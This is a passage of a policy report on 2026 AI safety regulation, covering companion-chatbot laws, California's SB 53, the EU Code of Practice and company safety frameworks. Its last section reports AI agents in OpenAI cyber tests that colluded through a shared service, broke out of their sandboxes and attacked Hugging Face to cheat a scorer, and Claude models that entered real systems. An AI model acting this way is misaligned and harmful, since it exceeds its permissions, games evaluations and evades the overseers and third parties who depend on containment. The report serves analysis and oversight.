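State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida was the first, in June 2026, and a federal judge sent its case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Eight more states sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded safety claims about a harmful product, and the secondary charge as collecting children's data without proper consent. Oregon filed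 a $2 billion suit in November over age checks and parental controls, according to EconoTimes' *Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit* (2026).

The states' two charges match the two meanings of protection. OpenAI could fix the data problem with consent forms and better age checks, but it would still have to defend what ChatGPT told people. The main charge also creates a risk for any vendor that advertises its product as safe because it meets a checklist, since a state suing over misleading claims can use the advertisement as evidence.

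### What SB 243 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York had passed a similar law earlier in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). The California law covers "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. That probably includes some general assistants such as ChatGPT. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, so it would not cover a phone company's assistant even if a customer told the assistant that he wanted to die.

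| Duty | For whom | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the chatbot is AI, if a reasonable person would be misled | All users | Notice |
| Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | All users | Notice |
| Maintain a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services | All users | Safeguard |
| Publish details of the protocol | The public | Publication |
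| Disclose that the chatbot is AI | Known minors | Notice |
| Remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is AI | Known minors | Notice |
| Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions | Known minors | Safeguard |
| Report yearly on referrals and protocols, from July 2027 | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention | Report |
| Use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation | The operator itself | Method |

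Six of the nine duties require giving someone information. The crisis protocol comes closest to being based on a model of harm, because it identifies a person in danger, a way the chatbot could make things worse and a step that might help. But the law sets no minimum success rate for the protocol, and it requires a referral only when a user "expresses" suicidal thoughts, which the retired teacher arguably never did.

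The yearly report won't fill that gap. Suppose one app has 2,000 suicidal users and refers half of them. Another has 1,000 suicidal users and refers 950 of them, along with 50 users who aren't suicidal. Both would report 1,000 referrals, although the first missed 1,000 suicidal users and the second missed 50.

The duties towards minors apply only if the operator knows that the user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages. The law firm Skadden, in *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), advised operators that they might need to update their disclosures and implement safety protocols to comply. This advice is sensible, and a legal department could update the disclosures quickly.

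At the same time, Governor Gavin Newsom was considering AB 1064, a bill based on outcomes that would have banned companies from offering minors a companion chatbot foreseeably capable of, among other things, encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it could bar minors from these products altogether. That was a fair worry, since almost any language model is foreseeably capable of saying almost anything.

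No state agency has the job of enforcing SB 243. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. No judgment under the law appears to have been reported so far. The deaths in the best-known cases happened before it took effect, so those families rely on older product liability and negligence law.

### Whether the notices help

The evidence on "I am an AI" notices is mostly discouraging, though thin. When Setzer was using Character.AI, it already displayed a reminder that everything its characters said was made up. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes researchers on "artificial intimacy" who found that many users know they are talking to software and still find the relationship meaningful. A notice can't protect such users by telling them what they already know. The committee also quotes Minnesota's attorney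 general, who warned that companion chatbots are designed to seem human despite the reminders.

A referral to a crisis line is more useful in principle because it gives the person something to do. But if OpenAI's account of the Raine case is accurate, more than 100 suggestions to seek help didn't prevent Adam's death. One case can't show whether referrals work, since people who called a hotline and recovered don't appear in lawsuits. The case does suggest that a chatbot can give the required referral and then undermine it in the next sentence.

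An operator could answer the question with a trial, supervised by clinicians, in which it randomly varied the wording and timing of its referrals and measured how many people followed the link. Nobody appears to have published such a trial of the notices in SB 243.

### How chatbots respond to people at risk

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million users, that was roughly 1.2 million people a week, so even a low failure rate would affect many people.

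*Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger independent tests of how chatbots answer questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions by how dangerous a direct answer could be. The researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, for a total of 9,000 answers. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions in the most dangerous group. In the next most dangerous group, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%.

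Gemini's low figure isn't clearly the best result, because Gemini also tended to avoid harmless questions, and a worried parent looking for facts needs an answer. The main finding was that the chatbots handled the extremes of risk well but barely distinguished among the intermediate levels, where clinicians need much of their skill.

*Expressing Stigma and Inappropriate Responses Prevents LLMs from Safely Replacing Mental Health Providers* (Moore et al., 2025) compares how therapists and language models respond to short messages from imagined patients with problems such as delusions and suicidal thoughts. Therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time and the models less than 80%.

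OpenAI reports that it retrained GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 clinicians and tested it on over 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automated grader judged 91% of the new model's answers acceptable, compared with 77% for the previous version, so failures fell by about three-fifths. However, OpenAI chose the conversations and the standard. The clinicians who reviewed its models' answers also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so the 91% score partly reflects whose judgement the grader followed.

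Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are a poor guide to what a chatbot would do today. The problem of long conversations may last longer. OpenAI acknowledged on the day of the Raine lawsuit that its safety training could become less reliable as an exchange grew, which McBain and colleagues couldn't detect because they tested single questions. Even without that decline, a longer exchange gives a chatbot more chances to make a mistake. If it handled each dangerous message correctly 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would have a 13% chance of getting through 200 such messages without a mistake.

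### Adam's Law

California's second attempt, Senate Bill 1119 (Adam's Law), is much closer to a harm model. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) includes a photograph of Adam's mother, Maria Raine, at an event with legislators that day.

The text that CalMatters (2026) publishes begins with "covered harms" to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. From July 2027, an operator that admits children must assess these risks before releasing a new chatbot and take reasonable measures against them. By default, a child can chat for one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, and the chatbot doesn't carry memories between conversations. Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 listed chatbot behaviors, such as simulating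 romantic interest or discouraging a child from talking to a trusted adult about a danger. If a child is in imminent danger, the operator must alert a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line.

Operators must either determine each user's age or treat every user as a child, so they can't avoid these duties by not asking about age. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect that a user's own statement of age won't be enough. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one, and children who suffer actual harm can sue.

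The bill became more like a checklist as legislators amended it. The July version required operators to assess how likely each harm was, using data from actual use. The signed version requires a summary of the results of "any evaluation". Legislators also removed a general duty, included in another draft, not to expose minors to an unreasonable risk. Audits are now required every two years instead of annually, starting by 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. That exemption probably covers most specialist companion apps, including the kind that prompted the first lawsuits.

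Industry groups had called the bill overly prescriptive. Companies have also been drafting chatbot rules for other states that would exempt some of their key products, according to *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026).

One amendment improved the bill's rules on keeping children's conversations. Under the July draft, these would have been deleted within 48 hours by default, as a privacy measure. The signed law requires operators to keep records that indicate serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years once they have alerted a parent or learned of such harm. With these records, a grieving family can find out what the chatbot said, and investigators can learn from it.

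SB 243's special duties towards minors appear to lapse when Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months before most of their replacements begin. Adam's Law also allows a chatbot to try to diagnose or treat a child only if the Food and Drug Administration regulates it as a medical device and HIPAA applies to it. The FDA reviews whether a device is safe and works, but HIPAA's coverage depends largely on who runs the service and how they bill. A charity's free counselling app could therefore meet the FDA condition but be barred from treating children because HIPAA doesn't cover it, even if it is just as safe as an app that HIPAA does cover.

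### Categories built from incidents

An operator preparing a risk assessment under Adam's Law will need a list of ways that chatbots hurt children. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, offers a method for building one from expert advice and real events. She started with five guides from the American Psychological Association and two child-safety organisations. She then searched two public databases of AI incidents, found about 250 that mentioned children or students, and kept 90 as relevant. Most fitted the categories already in the guides, which is some evidence that the experts hadn't missed anything major. But the databases contain mainly extreme cases that reached the news, so they reveal little about common harms that draw less attention.

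The six resulting categories were education, exploitation, harmful content, mental health, privacy, and relationships. Kong tested only education, so the results don't show how a filter would treat a suicidal child. A language model used 13 incidents to write 65 harmful requests, more than half of them about cheating, and also wrote 65 harmless ones. Three versions of Meta's Llama Guard caught only 48% to 51% of the harmful requests. The best version raised only about four or five false alarms, so it missed half the harmful requests mainly because it didn't detect what was harmful about them. This is unsurprising, since a request for exam answers, like a skipped legal assessment, contains nothing violent or hateful.

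Kong notes that researchers have paid little attention to regulatory standards as a source of categories, but she doesn't use them either. Adding them looks feasible, since five of her six categories, all but education, correspond to something in Adam's Law. The law also covers discrimination, which has no category of its own in her list.

Compliance and safety testing match most closely on relationships, where Adam's Law names specific behaviour. A tester could take an incident in which a chatbot came between a child and his parents, write 50 long conversations based on it, and count how often a new model discourages the child from asking an adult for help. The count would be evidence of compliance with a clause of the law, and would also measure how often the model does something that could lead to a child's death.

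## Frontier AI laws in California and the EU

Adam's Law lists ways that a chatbot can hurt a child. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, and an EU code of practice for the most capable AI models similarly list ways that AI could cause a disaster. Lawmakers borrowed from AI companies, which had already written down how their models might help someone kill many people. These rules are therefore the best counterexample to the idea that AI companies take their definition of safety from the law.

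### More than 50 people or $1 billion

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its most demanding requirements apply to large frontier developers, whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. Probably only a handful of companies qualify.

The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy from a database of AI laws, defines a "catastrophic risk" in two parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

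- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

SB 53 includes a model of harm in the statute itself. Unlike California's 2002 breach law, its definition covers how the harm comes about.

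Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must both meet the harm threshold and involve one of the three routes, so the definition leaves out some serious harms. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these requirements as alternatives, which would make every escape from a developer's control a catastrophic risk.

| Event | Enough harm? | Listed route? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model coaches a cult through making a nerve agent, which kills 80 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
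| An agent acting alone shuts down hospital systems, and 60 patients die | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals use a model in a ransomware attack that costs $3 billion, directing every stage themselves | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| An agent escapes its developer's control and copies another company's files, worth $20 million | No | Yes | No |
| A companion chatbot contributes to 60 suicides over a year | Not in a single incident | No | No |

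The ransomware case is the oddest omission, because AI companies treat help for human hackers as a central danger in their own policies, and so does the EU. Perhaps the legislators thought that criminal law already dealt with people who direct attacks.

### A plan that the company writes for itself

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model's abilities are dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. With each new model, the company must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

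SB 53 lets each company set its own thresholds and safeguards. A company would apparently comply if it counted a model as dangerous only when the model could build a nuclear bomb unaided, and then honestly followed a plan based on that threshold. The assumed harms therefore determine what the plan covers, while the duties (publish, summarise, update once a year) would fit easily on a checklist.

SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, went further than SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have required a way to shut a model down completely, yearly outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation. SB 53 allows 15 days for most incident reports and caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Only the Attorney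 General can sue to collect it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

The lawyers Kumayama, Levi and colleagues point out in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that the law also creates no new liability for harm. If a model helped a cult make nerve gas, the victims' families would have to rely on older law.

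The list of incidents that a company must report is probably the weakest part. It has four entries:

1. Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

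If a foreign spy agency copied a frontier model's weights in March and nobody was hurt until November, SB 53 would not require the company to report the theft in March. The EU's code gives developers five days to report a serious security breach of this kind.

No AI disaster on the scale SB 53 addresses is known to have happened, so counting victims can't show whether the law works. Near misses are the best evidence available, and only the fourth entry in the law's list of reportable incidents covers them.

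### The EU's four risks

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act's wording is broad, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice that explains how developers can comply. They wrote its safety chapter in nine months, according to the chairs' statement in the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

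The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is voluntary. It warns that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the EU AI Act, a kind of warning that vendors' questionnaires rarely include.

Companies that sign the code must assess four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. They must also look for other risks, apply safeguards, monitor models after release and report serious incidents. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) summarises systemic risk under the code as a severe, Union-wide threat to public health, safety, democracy or the environment. This definition is vaguer than SB 53's threshold of 50 victims, but it can cover slow damage to an election, which SB 53 would miss.

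### From company policy to law and back

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It described levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research institute GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies. It describes these policies as a foundation for SB 53, the EU's rules and New York's RAISE Act.

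The Californian legislators acknowledged in their findings that the major developers had already voluntarily made it an industry practice to publish such frameworks, but added that not all of these developers reported enough. Anthropic says the frameworks that the EU code requires build on its own policy. Anthropic has an interest in claiming the credit, but the dates and the legislators' findings support its claim.

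Rules based on existing company practice are quick to write and easy to follow, but for the same reason they may not require much. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it formalised "achievable transparency practices" that responsible labs already followed. The main benefit is that a company can no longer drop a practice entirely when it becomes inconvenient.

Regulation soon began to influence safety frameworks in turn. In August 2025, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, released a template for a safety framework, with sample wording and blanks to fill in. The template drew mainly on the EU code and secondarily on companies' existing policies. Anthropic had invented this kind of document less than two years earlier to explain its own reasoning, and a company could now produce one by filling in a form.

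Anthropic and OpenAI then each wrote a document for legal compliance, separate from their existing safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Californian and EU rules, and said its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

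### What appears in only one document

The table compares Anthropic's summary of its compliance framework with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026). It also compares OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| | Only in the legal document | Only in the voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: risks | Cyberattacks; nuclear and radiological weapons; loss of control as a separate risk | AI that automates AI research |
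| Anthropic: thresholds | Capability tiers for those risks | A model that could compress two years of AI progress into one |
| Anthropic: commitments | None evident from the summary | Overall risk reports every three to six months; a public list of safety goals; matching rivals' better safeguards at similar cost |
| OpenAI: risks | Harmful manipulation; loss of control as a separate risk | AI self-improvement as a separate risk |
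| OpenAI: size of harm | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI: commitments | Deciding every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models | Halting development at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards |

Anthropic's voluntary policy and compliance framework are evidence that the law can make a company keep covering risks it has dropped from its own policy. Version 3.0 of the voluntary policy removed nuclear and radiological weapons and its references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund suspect that Anthropic had come to think these unlikely to cause a catastrophe. SB 53 names both kinds of weapon and cyberattacks, and the compliance framework covers them all. The agent break-ins of July 2026 strengthen the case for including cyberattacks in the law, although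 they fell far short of its harm threshold.

The same update dropped Anthropic's best-known promise, which was to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Two months earlier, Anthropic had written that SB 53 would stop companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly". Anthropic explained this change openly, arguing that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals and lose its influence over safety. It also argued that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

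Williams and Freund at first disliked the change, and still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release an unacceptably risky model. They became more positive because the old promise had an escape clause in a footnote, and because Anthropic explains in its new risk reports why it decided to go ahead. Anthropic's existing safeguards stayed in place. But Anthropic sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress, so readers of the reports still have to trust it on the points where a pause would have hurt it most.

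OpenAI's legal document covers disasters that kill as few as 50 people, while its voluntary policy covers those that kill thousands. A less capable model might be enough to cause the smaller disasters, but the legal document's upper tiers for weapons and hacking repeat the voluntary thresholds almost word for word. For example, both documents set a threshold at models that give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Broadening the official definition of a catastrophe seems to have had little effect on what OpenAI tests for.

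SB 53 counts people who are killed or seriously injured, while the definition in OpenAI's document mentions only "greater than 50 fatalities". A gas attack that killed ten people and blinded 500 would clearly meet the statute's threshold but not OpenAI's. OpenAI probably didn't mean to exclude such an attack, since the document also says that it covers catastrophic risks as the law defines them. But an employee who relies on the shorter definition could miss it.

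The two documents differ more at the top level. Under the voluntary policy, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with "Critical" abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. In the legal document, OpenAI says only that it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

That promise soon applied. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework after a model called Astra had come close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level and described stronger safeguards for its release. The promise was weaker than it sounded, because OpenAI could end a halt by specifying the safeguards itself, but it was still stronger than anything in the document OpenAI had named as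 its framework under SB 53.

SB 53 may encourage this split, because it penalises a large developer that breaks its own plan but sets no minimum for what the plan must contain. Suppose one company promises to stop training at a certain threshold, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both continue training past the threshold, only the first has broken the law, so a careful lawyer would advise against the first promise. A company with two documents can put its more ambitious commitments in the one that SB 53 doesn't enforce.

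SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company can therefore change its voluntary policy but can't lie about it. Limiting enforcement has a benefit, because companies would probably publish less about dangers they don't yet know how to handle if every sentence of a safety policy could lead to a fine.

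### Manipulation comes back without a test

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework included persuasion as a risk to measure, and OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" on persuasion in 2024. The April 2025 version removed the category. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it would instead use its terms of service to restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and watch for violations after release.

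Three months later, the EU code listed harmful manipulation among its four risks, and in May 2026 the risk reappeared in OpenAI's legal document. The EU rules are almost certainly the reason, because SB 53 doesn't mention manipulation and OpenAI wrote the document to comply with the EU rules.

But OpenAI has no table of capability tiers for manipulation, as it does for the other three risks. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand, much as it said in April 2025. So the law led OpenAI to restore the heading and a definition, but not the measurement it had dropped.

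OpenAI's position is reasonable for some cases. A propagandist who runs 10,000 fake accounts is dangerous mainly because of the accounts, and a company can look for those. But OpenAI can't use monitoring to find out, before releasing a new model, whether it is much better than the last one at talking people out of voting. It could find out by running a trial that measures people's opinions before and after a conversation with the model.

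The voluntary policy's selection rules help explain why OpenAI dropped manipulation from it. OpenAI tracks a risk most closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible at that scale without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These rules are sensible for setting priorities, but requiring a risk to be measurable favours dangers that already have a good test. The last rule counts against gradual harms, including the loss of trust that a long influence campaign might cause.

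### What 194,955 exam questions test

The usual public benchmarks are inadequate for assessing all four EU risks. Prandi and colleagues reviewed five developers' documents to see which benchmarks the developers reported, then chose six question sets to compare with the EU code. One of the six, Humanity's Last Exam, didn't appear in those documents, but they included it to see whether a newer test did better.

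The code lists 13 capabilities, such as making copies of itself, and nine tendencies, such as inventing facts. Experts labelled 597 questions according to which of these each question tested. Three language models then labelled the same questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels matched the experts' most closely. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. It was then used to label all 194,955 questions.

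| What the questions test | Questions | Average share of each benchmark's relevant questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to invent facts ("hallucination") | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Manipulating or persuading people | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive hacking | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN weapons | 17 | 0.004% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
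| Copying or improving itself | 0 | 0% |
| Automating AI research | 0 | 0% |

(The shares overlap because one question can count in several rows.)

The zeros are the most important result, and they are plausible. Five of the six sets consist mostly of short-answer or multiple-choice questions on schoolbook knowledge, reasoning or bias, which cannot show whether a model would switch off its own monitoring. A small doubt remains because the experts' sample probably contained no questions about evading oversight, in which case nobody checked whether Gemini would classify one correctly.

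The raw totals are less meaningful than they look. A wrong answer on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, counts as hallucination even if the model didn't know the subject. About 100,000 of the 115,700 MMLU questions also appear to be practice material that its makers gathered from other tests. Developers don't use these questions when they report a score, so including them inflates the raw totals. They affect the averages less because the averages weight each benchmark equally.

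Prandi and colleagues also estimate that 88.2% of the questions cover the risk of harmful manipulation, and infer that the industry is well equipped to measure misinformation and stereotyping. But nearly all of those questions test for hallucination or bias, and a factual error, such as a wrong date for a battle, is not manipulation. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, test manipulation or persuasion directly, so the benchmarks cover this risk nearly as poorly as they cover the others.

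The study shows that the scores most developers published in 2025 were nearly useless as evidence on three of the EU's four risks, and in practice on all four. A regulator who wants evidence on these risks has to rely on tests that the developer designs, runs or pays for. The study doesn't show that AI companies fail to test for dangerous abilities, because it left out their own tests and the confidential ones that outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research run for them. It also left out SecureBio, a biology benchmark that its own survey found at OpenAI and Anthropic.

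### Waiting for the standards

The EU's rules for frontier models took effect on time, but its rules for "high-risk" AI were delayed. High-risk systems include software that helps decide who gets a job, a place at school or a loan, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices and toys. The duties for the first of these two groups were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but a new regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them.

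| Systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2030 |

The law firm Cooley, which lists these dates, says the delay happened mainly because technical standards were late. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also gives the standards problem as a cause. EU product laws usually state a general goal, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. European standards bodies then write detailed specifications, and a company that follows them can presume that it complies. Without the specifications, a maker of hiring software would know its duty but not what proof a regulator would accept.

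There is a fair case for the delay, since it is hard to justify fining a small firm for missing a target that nobody has defined. Yet the firm doesn't need a European standard to ask who its software might wrongly reject, or to compare the results for men and women. Lawmakers postponed the duty to prevent harm because the means of proving compliance wasn't ready. An applicant rejected by a biased tool in 2027 can still use older discrimination law, but she loses the protection of checks that should have happened before the tool was used on her.

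The wait may be longer than the table shows. According to Orrick, a stand-alone system on the market before December 2027 will face the new duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, so vendors have a reason to launch early and then avoid substantial changes.

The frontier rules met their deadlines. Their code took nine months, partly because its drafters could build on policies that companies already followed, and it covered a few developers and four named risks. The high-risk duties apply to thousands of very different products, and there were fewer existing policies to draw on, which helps explain their delay.

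The regulation that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about four months after the regulation came into force. It covers systems built for this purpose, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban could take effect without a technical standard because it describes the harm and leaves companies to work out how to prevent it. Courts may well disagree about what "reasonable" means, but victims have some protection in the meantime.

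Lawmakers also rejected a proposal to drop a registration requirement, which would have made the high-risk rules harder to enforce. Cooley reports that a company must still enter its system in an EU database if it decides the system is exempt, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. New York's hiring-tool law has no such register.

### The first complaint under SB 53

In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), these safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging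 safety research.

The dispute is about one row of a table. The last column requires these safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber ability, and states no exception. The column beside it gives the reason: an ability to hack, "in conjunction with" an ability to work alone for long periods, might let a model get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI reads the two columns together and says it needs the safeguards only when a model has both abilities. It says GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the ability to work alone for long periods.

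OpenAI conceded the wording was "ambiguous". It also said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and had relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks alone, and that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

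The framework's text alone doesn't settle whether High cyber ability triggers these safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis from April 2025, long before the dispute, concluded that it "probably" does. Another table in the framework supports OpenAI's position, because it calls for a report on such safeguards when a model combines long-range autonomy with a High ability.

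The reasoning about harm supports the Midas Project's position. The danger is that a model escapes its controls, and a company that can't measure autonomy well can't be confident that its model won't. OpenAI's later legal document describes treating some models as past a threshold because the company couldn't rule out that they were. If OpenAI had taken the same approach to autonomy in February, it would have applied the safeguards.

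The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have been reported since. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) had predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Midas Project's complaint fits that prediction. But it also counts in the law's favour, because the group could build its case by comparing OpenAI's published plan with its published safety report. Before SB 53, a mismatch between the two would mostly have embarrassed the company.

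Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called a possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

Enforcement began even more recently in the EU, where the AI Office gained the power on 2 August 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

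California has since turned to the July break-ins. The state announced a subpoena to OpenAI in September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company in November (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the July incident had triggered none of the law's disclosure rules. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and testing, looking for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. This change would bring some near misses under the law before anyone is hurt. It would not clearly cover a model that breaks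 out of its test environment and damages only its own developer's systems, or a spy agency that steals a model's weights.

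## The 2026 agent break-ins: what existing checklists would have caught

The incident that led OpenAI to ask for a stronger SB 53 began in July 2026, when the company was testing how well its own models could hack. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent must break into practice software and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could measure their full ability.

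The agents could reach one shared service, Artifactory, which supplied them with software packages. They found they could also leave each other notes there. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They reached the internet through flaws in Artifactory, then used login credentials that some Hugging Face users had left exposed online. After that, according to OpenAI's technical report, they downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems.

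The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the agents had already worked out the right flag by a shortcut. But they had read that the scorer also checked how an agent got its flag, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about fooling it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so these agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

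Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and connected to the internet. In September Anthropic added a fourth case and judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It had missed that case in its first search, which covered 141,000 transcripts. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases.

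### The Hugging Face attack against five lists

The table puts the July attack through five of the lists that vendors and regulators use.

| List | Closest item | Best likely result | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| PII and PHI filters | Detecting passwords and access keys | Detection | The agents passed credentials through tool calls, which many filters skip |
| Data residency | Keeping data in an agreed region | None | The agents took credentials from Hugging Face servers in four regions |
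| SOC 2 | Access limits, network separation, response to alerts | Prevention, if the audit covered research systems | The vendor chooses which systems the report covers |
| SB 53 | Safety framework; incident report | A report, and probably not even that | Nobody died or was injured |
| EU Code of Practice | Safeguards against cyberattacks and loss of control; incident report | Prevention, if the code applied | The main model was for internal research only |

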